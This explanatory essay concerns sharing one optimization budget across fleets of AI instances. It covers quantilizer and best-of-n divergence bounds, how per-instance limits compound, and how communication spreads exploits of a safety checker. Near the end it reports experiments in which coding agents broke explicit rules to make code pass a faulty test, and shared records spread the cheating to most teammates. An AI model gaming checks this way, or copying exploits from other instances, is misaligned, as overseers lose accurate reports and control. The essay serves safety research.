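# Sharing one optimization budget across many AI instances and cooperating agents

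## What is an optimization budget, and why might many AI systems need to share one?

An optimization budget is a limit on how hard an AI system may search for actions that score well on a test. The test might be a safety check that every proposed action has to pass, and the limit might be the number of candidate plans the system may try before choosing one. A limit is useful because no check is perfect. The check will mostly be right about the plans a system proposes after trying a few ordinary ones, but a system that tries a million and keeps the top scorer may well end up with a plan that scores highly because the check is wrong about it.

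Researchers have studied such limits mainly for one system making one decision. But a developer can run thousands of copies, or instances, of the same system at once. Each instance can stay within its own limit while together they search thousands of times harder than one would. A global optimization budget would set a single limit on the total search by a fleet, meaning all the instances whose proposals go to the same check, whoever runs them. This is a proposal, and there is no public record of anyone using such a budget.

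### The checker

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of safety methods with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification defines, in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Together these parts form a checker, and an action goes ahead only if the action passes.

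For a system that controls part of an electricity grid, the world model would predict loads and voltages after each switching decision. The specification might cap the yearly probability of a blackout, and the verifier would have to show that the controller stays under that cap. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation can serve as the certificate in place of a complete proof of safety.

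The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, took up the idea in a program called Safeguarded AI. In *Safeguarded AI*, the program's first director, Dalrymple (2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous AI agent and keeps that agent within agreed guardrails. Frontier models would supply the gatekeeper's three components. The first would help people write the world model and the specifications, which human teams would audit. The second would search for proofs that a given controller stays within bounds, and a formally verified proof checker would confirm each proof. The third would retrain a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify.

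The program has since changed course. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, the program's current director, Ammann, says this is because frontier AI advanced faster than expected and timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow became less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to building tools for mathematical modeling and verification, and the program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £59 million in backing for the program and describes eight projects, totaling £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The program's stated aim is for fleets of AI agents to do the modeling and verifying. Large numbers of instances would therefore still work against shared models, but a universal gatekeeper, the most natural place to attach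 a global budget, is no longer the program's main route to safety.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argues that a trusted proof kernel, the small program that checks each proof, is much harder to game than a set of test cases, because a proof has to cover every case. But the proof covers only the cases in the world model. Where the world model is wrong, which is called a model error, a harmful action can still pass with a valid proof.

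Dalrymple and colleagues account for model errors with a short calculation. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy proven safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37 percent. The calculation depends on an accurate ε, and an error rate measured on ordinary behavior may not hold for a plan found by a strong search, because the search selects for whatever the model overrates.

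### Why stronger search finds model errors

A 2018 experiment with the video game Doom shows the mechanism. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behavior, describes how David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a simulator of the game from neural networks. One network compressed each frame and another predicted what would come next. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller entirely inside the simulator. In early runs, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from ever firing and extinguished fireballs that began to form, which is not how the real game works. It scored well by steering into situations far from the training data, where the simulator was wrong. Being able to read the simulator's hidden internal state helped, but the controller found the errors through many scored attempts, without anyone pointing them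 out.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the effect with a small numerical example. A system has three possible outputs. Output A has a true quality of 0.9 and output B 0.6, and each appears 49 percent of the time in ordinary use. Output C is a "hack" with a true quality of 0.4, and it appears 2 percent of the time. The score gives 60 percent weight to true quality and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature on which C does best, so A scores 0.62, B scores 0.48 and C scores 0.64. The score ranks A and B in the right order but ranks C, the worst output, highest.

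Now let the system search. In best-of-n selection, it draws n candidates at random from its ordinary behavior, scores them all and carries out the one with the highest score. The number n works as a dial for optimization pressure, the strength of the selection for high scores. Turning the dial on the three outputs gives these averages:

| Candidates tried (n) | Average score | Average true quality | Chance of choosing the hack |
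|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

The score keeps rising as the system considers more candidates, but true quality peaks at four, and from nineteen onward the system does worse than if it had not searched at all. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. It also allows for other patterns, including one in which true quality improves steadily with more search, so a limit would only reduce performance.

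The threshold also moves when the system changes. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), stronger generators more often produce wrong outputs that pass fixed checks, and adding more AI judges can make a system more likely to accept a wrong answer if the judges miss the same errors. A value of n that was safe for one model may be too high for its successor, even if the checker stays the same.

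### Measuring the pressure

Counting candidates works only for systems that search by drawing candidates. A more general measure compares the system's choices with a trusted distribution P, for example the actions a careful person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take them. If Q(a) is the probability that the system chooses action a, then the Kullback–Leibler divergence (from here on, simply the divergence) is

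$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_a Q(a)\,\log\frac{Q(a)}{P(a)}.$$

The divergence is in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the system behaves exactly like the trusted distribution, and it grows as the system favors actions that are rare under that distribution.

For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. That is about 1.4 nats for ten candidates, 3.6 for a hundred and 5.9 for a thousand, so searching ten times as much adds only a little over two nats to the bound. The true divergence can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives another bound, which depends on how likely each output was before the search and levels off once no better output is left to find. In the three-output example, a system that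 always chooses the hack has a divergence of log 50, or 3.9 nats, whether it tried a thousand candidates or a billion.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a condition under which limiting a system's divergence from its base behavior also limits the damage. If the gap between score and true value never exceeds a known function of the divergence, then no policy within a given limit can have a larger gap than the function allows at that limit. This nearly restates the assumption, and the paper acknowledges that finding such a function for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem. There is some evidence of a regular relationship. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a study of robot planners, cites earlier work on language models by Gao and colleagues, who fitted the fall in true quality to the square root of the divergence. It also cites a result that a different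 measure, the chi-squared divergence, supports guarantees that the divergence used above cannot.

### A bound for one decision

The quantilizer, named by Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), comes with a guarantee that doesn't require knowing where the model errors are. It ranks the actions in the trusted distribution by score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks at random among those, in proportion to their trusted probabilities. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it formally and notes that it imitates the trusted distribution when q = 1 and becomes an optimizer restricted to actions in that distribution as q approaches zero.

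Let c(a) ≥ 0 be the true cost of action a, which the designers may not know. The proof takes two lines:

$$Q(a)\le \frac{P(a)}{q}\quad\text{for every action } a,$$

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c]=\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)\,c(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_P[c].$$

The first line holds because the quantilizer picks from a slice of the trusted distribution P whose probabilities sum to q. Scaling that slice up to a total of one multiplies each probability in it by 1/q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under P, and the expected cost is at most 1/q times as high. For q = 0.1, according to MIRI's *New paper*, the cost is at most ten times that of relying on P.

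In the three-output example, the top tenth of the distribution is made up of the hack's full 2 percentage points and 8 points of output A. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore picks the hack 20 percent of the time, ten times its usual rate, but still raises average quality from 0.74 to 0.80. At q = 0.05, the hack's share doubles to 40 percent and average quality falls to 0.70, below the original 0.74. Best-of-n has a similar limit. It can only choose an action that appears among its n draws, so the probability of choosing action a is at most n times P(a).

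The value of the guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If careful people cause a disaster once in ten thousand decisions, the bound allows a 0.01-quantilizer to cause one in a hundred. The guarantee also assumes that the score may hide harms but not unlimited benefits. Carey shows that without this assumption, only plain imitation keeps a lower bound on performance. A penalty on unusual actions cannot replace the random choice. *When to use quantilization* explains that an agent that maximizes its score minus such a penalty tends to settle on one fixed action, which may carry all the hidden cost.

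The experimental results are less clear than the theory. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score differed from the real goal. On all three, the pure optimizers scored high but did badly at the real goal, and the quantilizers did better at it. But a quantilizer clearly beat simple imitation of human players on only one task, a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two, a car between hills and a pinball game.

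### From one instance to a fleet

A per-instance limit, such as four candidates per decision or q = 0.1, provides a guarantee for one decision by one instance. How that guarantee changes across a fleet depends on how the instances are connected.

In the simplest case, the AI systems never interact. A company might run ten thousand copies of a planning assistant for ten thousand customers, with no way for one customer's bad plan to hurt another customer. The copies still share the checker and therefore its model errors, and expected harm adds up across their decisions.

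The actions of separate AI instances can also combine even if the instances never communicate. Suppose ten thousand household assistants each move electricity use to the same cheap hour. Each plan passes when checked alone against a world model that assumes the other households will carry on as usual, but together the plans overload the network. The fleet's own behavior makes the model wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues warn of this general problem when they advise assuming that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. No instance had to search hard to cause the overload, so a limit on search alone might not prevent it.

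Finally, the instances may share what they find. If twenty-five instances, each limited to four candidates in the three-output example, pool their candidates and carry out the best one, they have run a best-of-100 search. The chance of choosing the hack rises from 8 percent to 87 percent, even though no instance has exceeded its limit. Shared stores of results are common in engineering. In the proof tools that Ammann describes, each agent works on its own copy of a database, the copies exchange their changes, and both successful paths and dead ends stay on record. This is a sensible way to find proofs, but it would also spread exploits just as readily.

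With a global budget, every decision would draw from one total. A ledger would record how much the fleet had reserved and used, and a budget holder, either an institution or a program, could refuse a decision once too little remained. The parts of this scheme come from fields that have mostly developed separately. Alignment theory supplies the limits on search, and information theory supplies the divergence. Differential privacy, a branch of statistics that limits what published results can reveal about any one person, already counts many queries against one total. Distributed computing has methods for keeping a common count across many machines.

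*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) applies differential privacy to best-of-n selection. If the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution, ordinary best-of-n exploits them without limit as n grows, whereas exploitation under the private version levels off. The result covers one selection rule with one scorer, and extending the accounting to a fleet of AI instances is still only an idea.

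## How do the limits on single instances add up?

Suppose M instances never exchange anything and each is a quantilizer, so no action is more than 1/q times as likely as under the trusted distribution. The total risk depends on whether each instance causes harm on its own or several cause it together. Published bounds cover a single agent making one or many decisions. The fleet totals below are new calculations that extend those bounds, and each takes a line or two of algebra.

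### When each instance causes its own harm

Let instance i take action aᵢ with a hidden cost cᵢ(aᵢ) ≥ 0, and let c be the expected cost of one decision under the trusted distribution. If the fleet's cost is the sum of these separate costs, then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{M} c_i(a_i)\Big]=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_Q[c_i(a_i)]\;\le\;\frac{M\,c}{q}.$$

The equality holds because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The inequality comes from applying the one-decision bound M times. For q = 0.1 and M = 10, the total is at most 100c. The total for ten decisions by careful people would be 10c, so the fleet's total is at most ten times that of the people it replaces, the same ratio as for one instance.

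The derivation doesn't require the instances to choose independently. If all ten copies ran with the same random seed and always made the same choice, the expected total would still be at most 100c, but there would be long periods without failures and then ten failures at once. Because the bound limits only the average, it allows this pattern as well as steady, small losses.

The expected number of catastrophes grows with M, even if the ratio of the fleet's risk to that of careful people making the same decisions stays constant. Suppose a careful person has a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe with each decision. A 0.1-quantilizer then has at most a one in a million chance, which may seem acceptable, but a million of them deciding once each could cause one catastrophe on average. The comparison also assumes that people would otherwise have made the same million decisions.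 AI systems are easy to copy, so many of their decisions may be ones that nobody would have made.

### When harm depends on the combination

Now let the cost be C(a₁, …, a_M), which can be any non-negative function of all the actions together. If the instances choose independently, their joint probability is a product, and the density ratios multiply:

$$Q(a_1,\dots,a_M)=\prod_{i=1}^{M}Q_i(a_i)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q^{M}}\prod_{i=1}^{M}P_i(a_i).$$

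Multiplying both sides by C and summing over all combinations gives an expected cost of at most c/qᴹ, where c is now the expected cost of a full round of M independent trusted choices. For q = 0.1 and M = 10, the factor 1/qᴹ is ten billion.

A fleet can reach that factor. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular actions, one from each instance, and each action has a trusted probability of 10 percent. Ten careful people would produce the combination once in ten billion rounds. If each action fills the top tenth of its instance's ranking, the ten quantilizers produce the combination every time, even though each one does only what one careful person in ten would do.

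The same ten-billion-fold increase is less alarming when the individual actions are rare. If each of the ten actions had a trusted probability of 1 percent, a 0.1-quantilizer would take it at most 10 percent of the time, and ten such quantilizers would complete the combination at most once in ten billion rounds, up from once in 10²⁰. The dangerous combinations are therefore those made up of ordinary actions, which a check on one instance is unlikely to flag.

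Many real harms probably lie somewhere between these extremes. If the total cost is a sum of non-negative terms, and each term depends on the actions of at most k instances, the same argument applied to each term gives a factor of 1/qᵏ. For ten independent instances with q = 0.1:

| What each harm depends on | Largest possible increase over trusted behavior |
|---|---|
| One instance's action | 10 times |
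| The actions of two instances | 100 times |
| The actions of three instances | 1,000 times |
| The actions of all ten | 10 billion times |

For harms that involve pairs of instances, the factor of 100 stays the same in a larger fleet, but there are many more pairs. Ten instances form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, so the baseline cost c can grow with the square of the fleet's size.

The same problem arises when a single agent makes a series of decisions. Taylor shows that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in these repeated games. The possible increase in hidden cost multiplies across independent choices, whether one instance makes ten of them or ten instances make one each. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and is scored on their sum, with every pair equally likely under the trusted distribution. If the agent picks each number from the top eighth of the range, both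 numbers are above 0.875. Such pairs make up only 1/64 of all pairs, so if the hidden cost lies entirely among them, the expected cost rises 64-fold.

The agent could instead rank whole pairs by their sum and pick from the best eighth, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. No hidden harm could then rise more than eightfold, the same limit as for a single decision made from the best eighth of options. This is the mathematical case for a global budget. A fleet that ranked its joint plans and applied a single q would keep the factor of 1/q however many instances it had, but it would need some way to rank combinations across the whole fleet. Ten instances choosing separately would each need a q of about 0.79 to keep the joint factor at ten.

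Costs don't always add, and assuming that they do can fail badly. Suppose a trading AI buys or sells one share every minute, and the trusted distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, then runs the file as a program after a million minutes. Whatever sequence of trades the AI makes, no single decision is more than twice as likely as it would be under the coin toss, so the additive bound puts the AI's cost at no more than twice the coin's. Yet one possible sequence is the source code of a dangerous AI. Independent quantilizers would almost certainly never produce it, because the profit on one trade is unrelated to the next bit of the code. But an agent aiming for that sequence could produce it while staying within the same limit at every step.

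### How small effects combine

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) deliberately use such a combination in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They study AIs that maximize a task score minus a penalty for impact, defined as the difference between the world with the AI switched on and the world in which it was never switched on. A single AI of this kind could not aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, because saving the Earth is a very large impact. They therefore propose two AIs, one to output the horizontal coordinate and the other to output the vertical.

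Each AI's objective counts only the worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other AI's coordinate, so giving a correct coordinate changes almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty. In fact both AIs are on, both give the correct coordinate, and the laser hits. This works only while neither AI can observe that the other is running.

To relate this to the bounds above, suppose each coordinate has 100 possible settings. A random pair then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the target. Getting one coordinate right raises the chance to 1 in 100, and getting both right guarantees a hit. Each AI's selection multiplies the chance by 100, so together they multiply it by 10,000.

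The combined effect is welcome here, but Armstrong and Levinstein list the harmful version among the known problems with their approach. A series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together even if none does alone. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch for one particular issue. Indifference would keep an AI from shaping its output to fit another's, but it could not stop separate effects from adding up. The laser hits its target precisely because two AIs ignore each other.

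Such a combination can happen without anyone designing it. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, uses the term accidental steering for when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, causing a failure like those a single agent causes by optimizing too hard. In one of the paper's models, each agent controls one variable and uses it as its measure of success. The true value to everyone rises with the sum of these variables until the sum passes a threshold, then turns negative. If the threshold is 100, each agent contributes 1, and the model's constant term is zero, then 100 agents produce a value of 100, but 101 agents produce a value of −101. The agents may all be trying to cooperate, but none can observe the others' variables, so none can tell when to stop.

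Overfishing works this way when each group of fishers watches only its own waters. Manheim also cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until they had priced an ordinary biology book at tens of millions of dollars. The paper describes four other types of failure. In one, coordination failure, agents with compatible goals may waste resources by bidding against each other. In the other three, an opponent exploits an agent's model, feeds the agent false or selected data, or takes control of its goal or outputs. A fleet of copies with no hostile outsiders would mainly be at risk of coordination failures and accidental steering.

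According to Manheim, quantilizers can help prevent accidental overoptimization but are not an effective defense against systemic failures from interaction between agents. This is consistent with the joint bound, even though the bound covers every non-negative cost, including costs from interaction. The household assistants that all move electricity use to the same cheap hour show why.

Suppose there are 10,000 homes, and the network fails if more than 2,000 of them run their appliances in the same cheap hour. Without assistants, each home has an independent 10 percent chance of choosing that hour. About 1,000 homes choose it, with a standard deviation of 30, and the chance of an overload is less than one in 10¹⁹². Now give every home a 0.5-quantilizer, which only avoids the worse half of the possible schedules. If every schedule that uses the cheap hour is in the better half, each home's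 chance of choosing it doubles to 20 percent. The expected number is now 2,000, and the network fails about half the time.

The joint bound still holds because it permits an increase of up to 2¹⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ times, a factor too large to guarantee anything. Each assistant applies very weak selection, and nothing about a single home shows that q = 0.5 is too loose. At q = 0.6, at most about 1,667 homes would be expected to choose the cheap hour, and an overload would be extremely unlikely. But finding that value requires knowing the network's capacity and how all the homes behave. A limit set by looking at one instance therefore gives no reliable protection, which supports Manheim's conclusion.

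Another way to get a useful guarantee is to restrict the kinds of cost it covers. Quantilization extends to an agent that moves through a finite set of states over many steps if the hidden cost is a sum of penalties, one for each state the agent visits, with no extra penalty for patterns across visits. The guarantee then depends on one ratio, the largest factor by which the agent visits any state more often than the trusted policy would, with later visits usually counting for less. An algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the computation stays manageable as the problem grows.

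This assumption of independent costs suits a fleet whose instances cause separate harms, but it fails for the trading program. The power network is an intermediate case. If the model's state includes the total load on the network, an overload is a state with its own penalty, and the ratio shows the danger clearly because overloads go from almost never happening to happening half the time. This works only if somebody thinks to include the load and the assistants, or whatever limits them, have access to its value.

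### Adding up divergences

Divergence is a more convenient unit for a ledger because it turns the multiplication into addition. For independent choices, the logarithm of the product of density ratios is the sum of their logarithms, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\prod_i Q_i\,\Big\|\,\prod_i P_i\Big)=\mathbb{E}_Q\Big[\sum_i\log\frac{Q_i(a_i)}{P_i(a_i)}\Big]=\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_i\,\|\,P_i).$$

A quantilizer's divergence is at most log(1/q), which is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1. Divergences add across independent instances, so the total for ten is at most 23 nats. That corresponds to a factor of e^23, or about ten billion, the same as before.

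Instances that never communicate can still be dependent, for example if they share a random seed. Suppose ten instances each choose between two actions that are equally likely under the trusted distribution, and a shared seed makes them all choose the same one. Each instance on its own still picks each action half the time, so its divergence is zero. But ten independent instances would all agree with probability only 1/512, so the joint divergence is log 512, or 6.2 nats. In general, when the trusted choices are independent, the joint divergence equals the sum of the separate divergences plus a term for how strongly the instances' actual choices depend on each other. That term is never negative, so adding up only the separate divergences can underestimate the joint divergence but never overestimate it.

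A similar issue arises when one agent acts many times. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a limit on an agent's divergence over its whole lifetime. For a system that chooses one step at a time, such as a language model generating tokens, the lifetime divergence is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. A small allowance per step can therefore add up to a large total.

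One experiment tested lifetime limits with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation with the base model, which played the student. The agent earned a reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent could diverge from the base model by a total of at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

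With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and when both sides stay silent, many such replies fit into one conversation. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish this pattern. After that, staying silent used very few nats because the base model was already likely to continue the pattern. With 10 nats, the agent switched to silence only some of the time. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base model above the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time.

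Making the conversations longer without raising the total divergence did not make the agent behave more normally. The average divergence per token fell, but empty replies stayed about as frequent with a total of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence instead of divergence per token.

They also explain why a loose lifetime limit can fail completely when the trusted policy is only a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. The imitator keeps many hypotheses about how the people behave, weights them by how well they fit the record, and averages their predictions. One hypothesis is that people will act as they always have until some unprecedented event, and will then do whatever maximizes the agent's score. The record can't count against this hypothesis because it doesn't contain the event. The hypothesis keeps a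 meaningful weight if a short program can describe the event and the score, because the imitator favors simple explanations.

The agent can wait for the event and then act as that hypothesis predicts. This increases the divergence once, by an amount that depends on how much program length the hypothesis adds. From then on, the agent can pursue a nearly maximal score, though the people behind the record might never have done so. More data helps very little. The simplest event still to come gets more complex as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

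One problem is that divergences do not add up like ordinary distances. Training can keep the trusted people's divergence from the imitator small, and a limit can do the same for the agent's, but the agent's divergence from the people can still be infinite. This happens if the agent sometimes takes an action that the people would never take but the imitator could not rule out. In the teacher experiment, 10 nats would be enough for an agent to always do something that would otherwise happen in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers do this even that often in real conversations, so the agents had probably moved further from human behavior than their limit suggested.

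The proof concerns an idealized imitator that no computer can run exactly, and the experiment confirms only parts of the argument. For instance, the silence was simple, but not because it maximized the reward, as the theory predicts. The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and uses the remaining probability to ask a human for help. With high probability, any policy within a given divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the trusted people. But no computer can run this imitator exactly either, and nobody has tested an approximation of it as a base for such limits.

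For a fleet, the budget used once to switch behavior matters more than the average use. Suppose switching to silence uses 10 nats per conversation. A per-instance limit of 10 nats then allows a thousand separate teachers to fall silent, using 10,000 nats in total, while a fleet-wide limit of 100 nats would allow only ten. This assumes that the baseline treats the instances separately. If a single Bayesian imitator predicts the whole fleet's behavior from its combined record, one short hypothesis can describe every instance switching at once. The proof still holds when all the instances' actions are written as a single sequence, and the fleet then uses the budget for switching only once, however many instances it has.

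### A thousand small searches or one large one

Best-of-n selection shows how much the total depends on what a fleet does with its candidates. The divergence of one such selection is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers often treated as exact. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* proves that if no output has a probability above δ, the bound is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when the system is unlikely to draw the same output twice. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) still uses the bound to connect best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning under a divergence limit.

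For n = 16, the bound is 1.8 nats. If a fleet of 1,000 instances each choose the best of their own 16 candidates, their total is at most 1,835 nats. If the fleet instead pools all 16,000 candidates and carries out only the best one, the bound is 8.7 nats. The fleet draws and scores the same number of candidates either way, but the bound for separate choices is more than 200 times as large.

The two totals matter for different risks. The 1,835 nats describe how unusual a thousand actions are together, with no single action accounting for more than 1.8 of them. This total is relevant to harms that build up across the fleet or depend on combinations of actions, such as the overloaded network. The 8.7 nats describe a single action that was selected much more strongly, which makes it more likely to exploit a rare error in the checker.

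Suppose one in every million candidate plans exploits a flaw in the checker's world model, and such a plan always gets the highest score. An instance with 16 candidates then carries out such a plan with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁶, or about 0.0016 percent. With 16,000 candidates, the probability is about 1.6 percent.

| | 1,000 separate winners | One winner overall |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates tried | 16,000 | 16,000 |
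| Actions carried out | 1,000 | 1 |
| Divergence bound per action | 1.8 nats | 8.7 nats |
| Total divergence bound | 1,835 nats | 8.7 nats |
| Chance that a given action exploits the flaw | 0.0016% | 1.6% |
| Chance that any action exploits the flaw | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The chance of at least one exploit is the same in both cases, because it depends only on whether the flaw turns up among the 16,000 candidates. But a bad action would be one of a thousand if the instances acted separately, and the fleet's only action if it carried out just the single winner, so each action carried out is about a thousand times as risky in the second case. This difference matters a great deal if one action controls something important or if many instances go on to copy it.

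Separate searches are more exposed to moderate errors in the checker. Suppose the exploit scores better than 99 percent of candidates but is not the best. An instance that finds it among 16 candidates will choose it 86 percent of the time, because usually none of the other 15 scores higher. In a pool of 16,000, about 160 candidates would be expected to score higher, so the fleet would almost never carry out the exploit. One large search therefore selects for the checker's most extreme errors, while many small searches also let moderate ones through.

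The divergence bound can also overstate the optimization pressure. If each instance chooses between only two equally likely outputs, its true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times it draws. A thousand such instances using best-of-16 have a total divergence of about 693 nats, but the formula gives 1,835. The formula is still a safe ceiling, but the amount by which it overstates the total grows with the number of instances.

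For the one-in-a-million flaw, fleet size matters far more than this imprecision. With 16 candidates each, about 43,000 instances together have an even chance of hitting the flaw at least once. A million instances try 16 million candidates, so the expected number of hits is 16, and the chance of none is about one in nine million. These probabilities assume independent draws. If the flaw appears only in certain situations and many instances face the same situation on the same day, the expected number is still 16, but the hits come in clusters.

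## What changes when the instances can communicate?

The calculations so far assume that no instance learns from another. In practice, instances often exchange messages, edit the same files or read a common store of results. Communication can make a fleet's search much faster. It also lets an instance use an exploit (an action that passes only because of an error in the checker) without having searched for one.

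### How communication speeds up a search

Statisticians study a simple version of collective search in the multi-armed bandit problem. A player faces a row of slot machines, called arms, each with an unknown average payout, and tries to find the best arm in as few pulls as possible. In *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013) studied how much faster k players can do this if they pull arms in parallel and must all commit to a good arm at the end.

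Players who never communicate gain nothing, because each has to solve the whole problem alone. If each of k players may broadcast one message at the end, each needs about √k times fewer pulls than it would alone. Players who reported every pull could act as one player making k pulls at a time and finish k times faster, but they can get the same speed-up with far less communication. Eight exchanges are enough for this if the players will accept any arm within 0.01 of the best.

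The square root arises because the players have to find a promising arm and then test it. Suppose only two of n arms give any reward, and telling those two apart takes about n pulls. A player who makes fn pulls, where f is a small fraction, has roughly an f chance of finding the best arm and can then pull it at most fn times. Together, k players make about kf²n useful pulls, so reaching the required n pulls means f must be about 1/√k.

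Hillel and colleagues left open whether a second exchange would help in general. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, showed that it does. When the players have a fixed amount of time, R − 1 exchanges give a speed-up of about k^((R−1)/R). Leaving out logarithmic factors, 10,000 players would do as follows:

| Exchanges | Speed-up | With 10,000 players |
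|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | k^(1/2) | 100 |
| Two | k^(2/3) | 464 |
| Three | k^(3/4) | 1,000 |

The number of exchanges needed for a nearly full speed-up grows only about as fast as the logarithm of k. Restricting instances to occasional communication would therefore do little to slow a large group of them.

Not all of this applies to a search for model errors. The bandit problem is hard because payouts are noisy, so players must pull an arm many times to judge it, and because they must agree on an answer. A checker with fixed rules gives the same result for the same action every time, so one success confirms an exploit. The instances also don't have to agree on which exploit to use. The bandit results apply better when the score varies from run to run, as it can when a language model is the judge.

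Many instances working against the same fixed checker find a first exploit faster than one instance would, even if they can't communicate. If one candidate in a million is an exploit, a thousand instances will find the first after trying about a thousand candidates each. Communication lets the instance that finds it share it with all the others in one message. Otherwise each instance has to find its own exploit, which takes a million candidates on average and about 7.5 million for the last of the thousand.

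Communication also speeds up discovery itself when an exploit has several steps. Suppose an instance has to find three steps in order and can recognize each one when it finds it. Each candidate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing the next step, and a thousand instances may try a thousand candidates each. If they work separately, the chance that any of them finds all three steps is about 1 in 6,000. If they share each step as soon as one of them finds it, the chance is 99.7 percent. In both cases, the instances try a million candidates in total and each stays within its limit.

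### What agents do when a teammate has cheated

These calculations assume that an instance will use whatever exploit it receives. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether AI agents do this, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. (An agent here is one live session that submitted work, counted once per round.)

Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. This is a small, visible example of an error in a checker. The agent's instructions were not to bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by breaking the rules to make its code pass.

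Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed the code that teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automated tests had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of agents cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work.

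Seeing a single accepted cheat made agents much more likely to cheat. When Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record showed, going from none to one raised the share of agents that cheated from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. The starting rate for gpt-5.6-luna was high because the team instructions included a sentence saying that code counts as accepted when it passes the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents cheated even when working alone with no teammates' work to look at. Without it, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. The first cheat in a fleet may therefore come early.

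A cheat in the record may spread because it shows a method or because its acceptance looks like permission, and there is evidence for both. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no author and no label, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 who saw nothing. Adding a label increased cheating much more. In one experiment, 96 percent of agents cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, but only 68 percent did when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. But most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which permission doesn't easily explain. They may have just learned that the trick existed.

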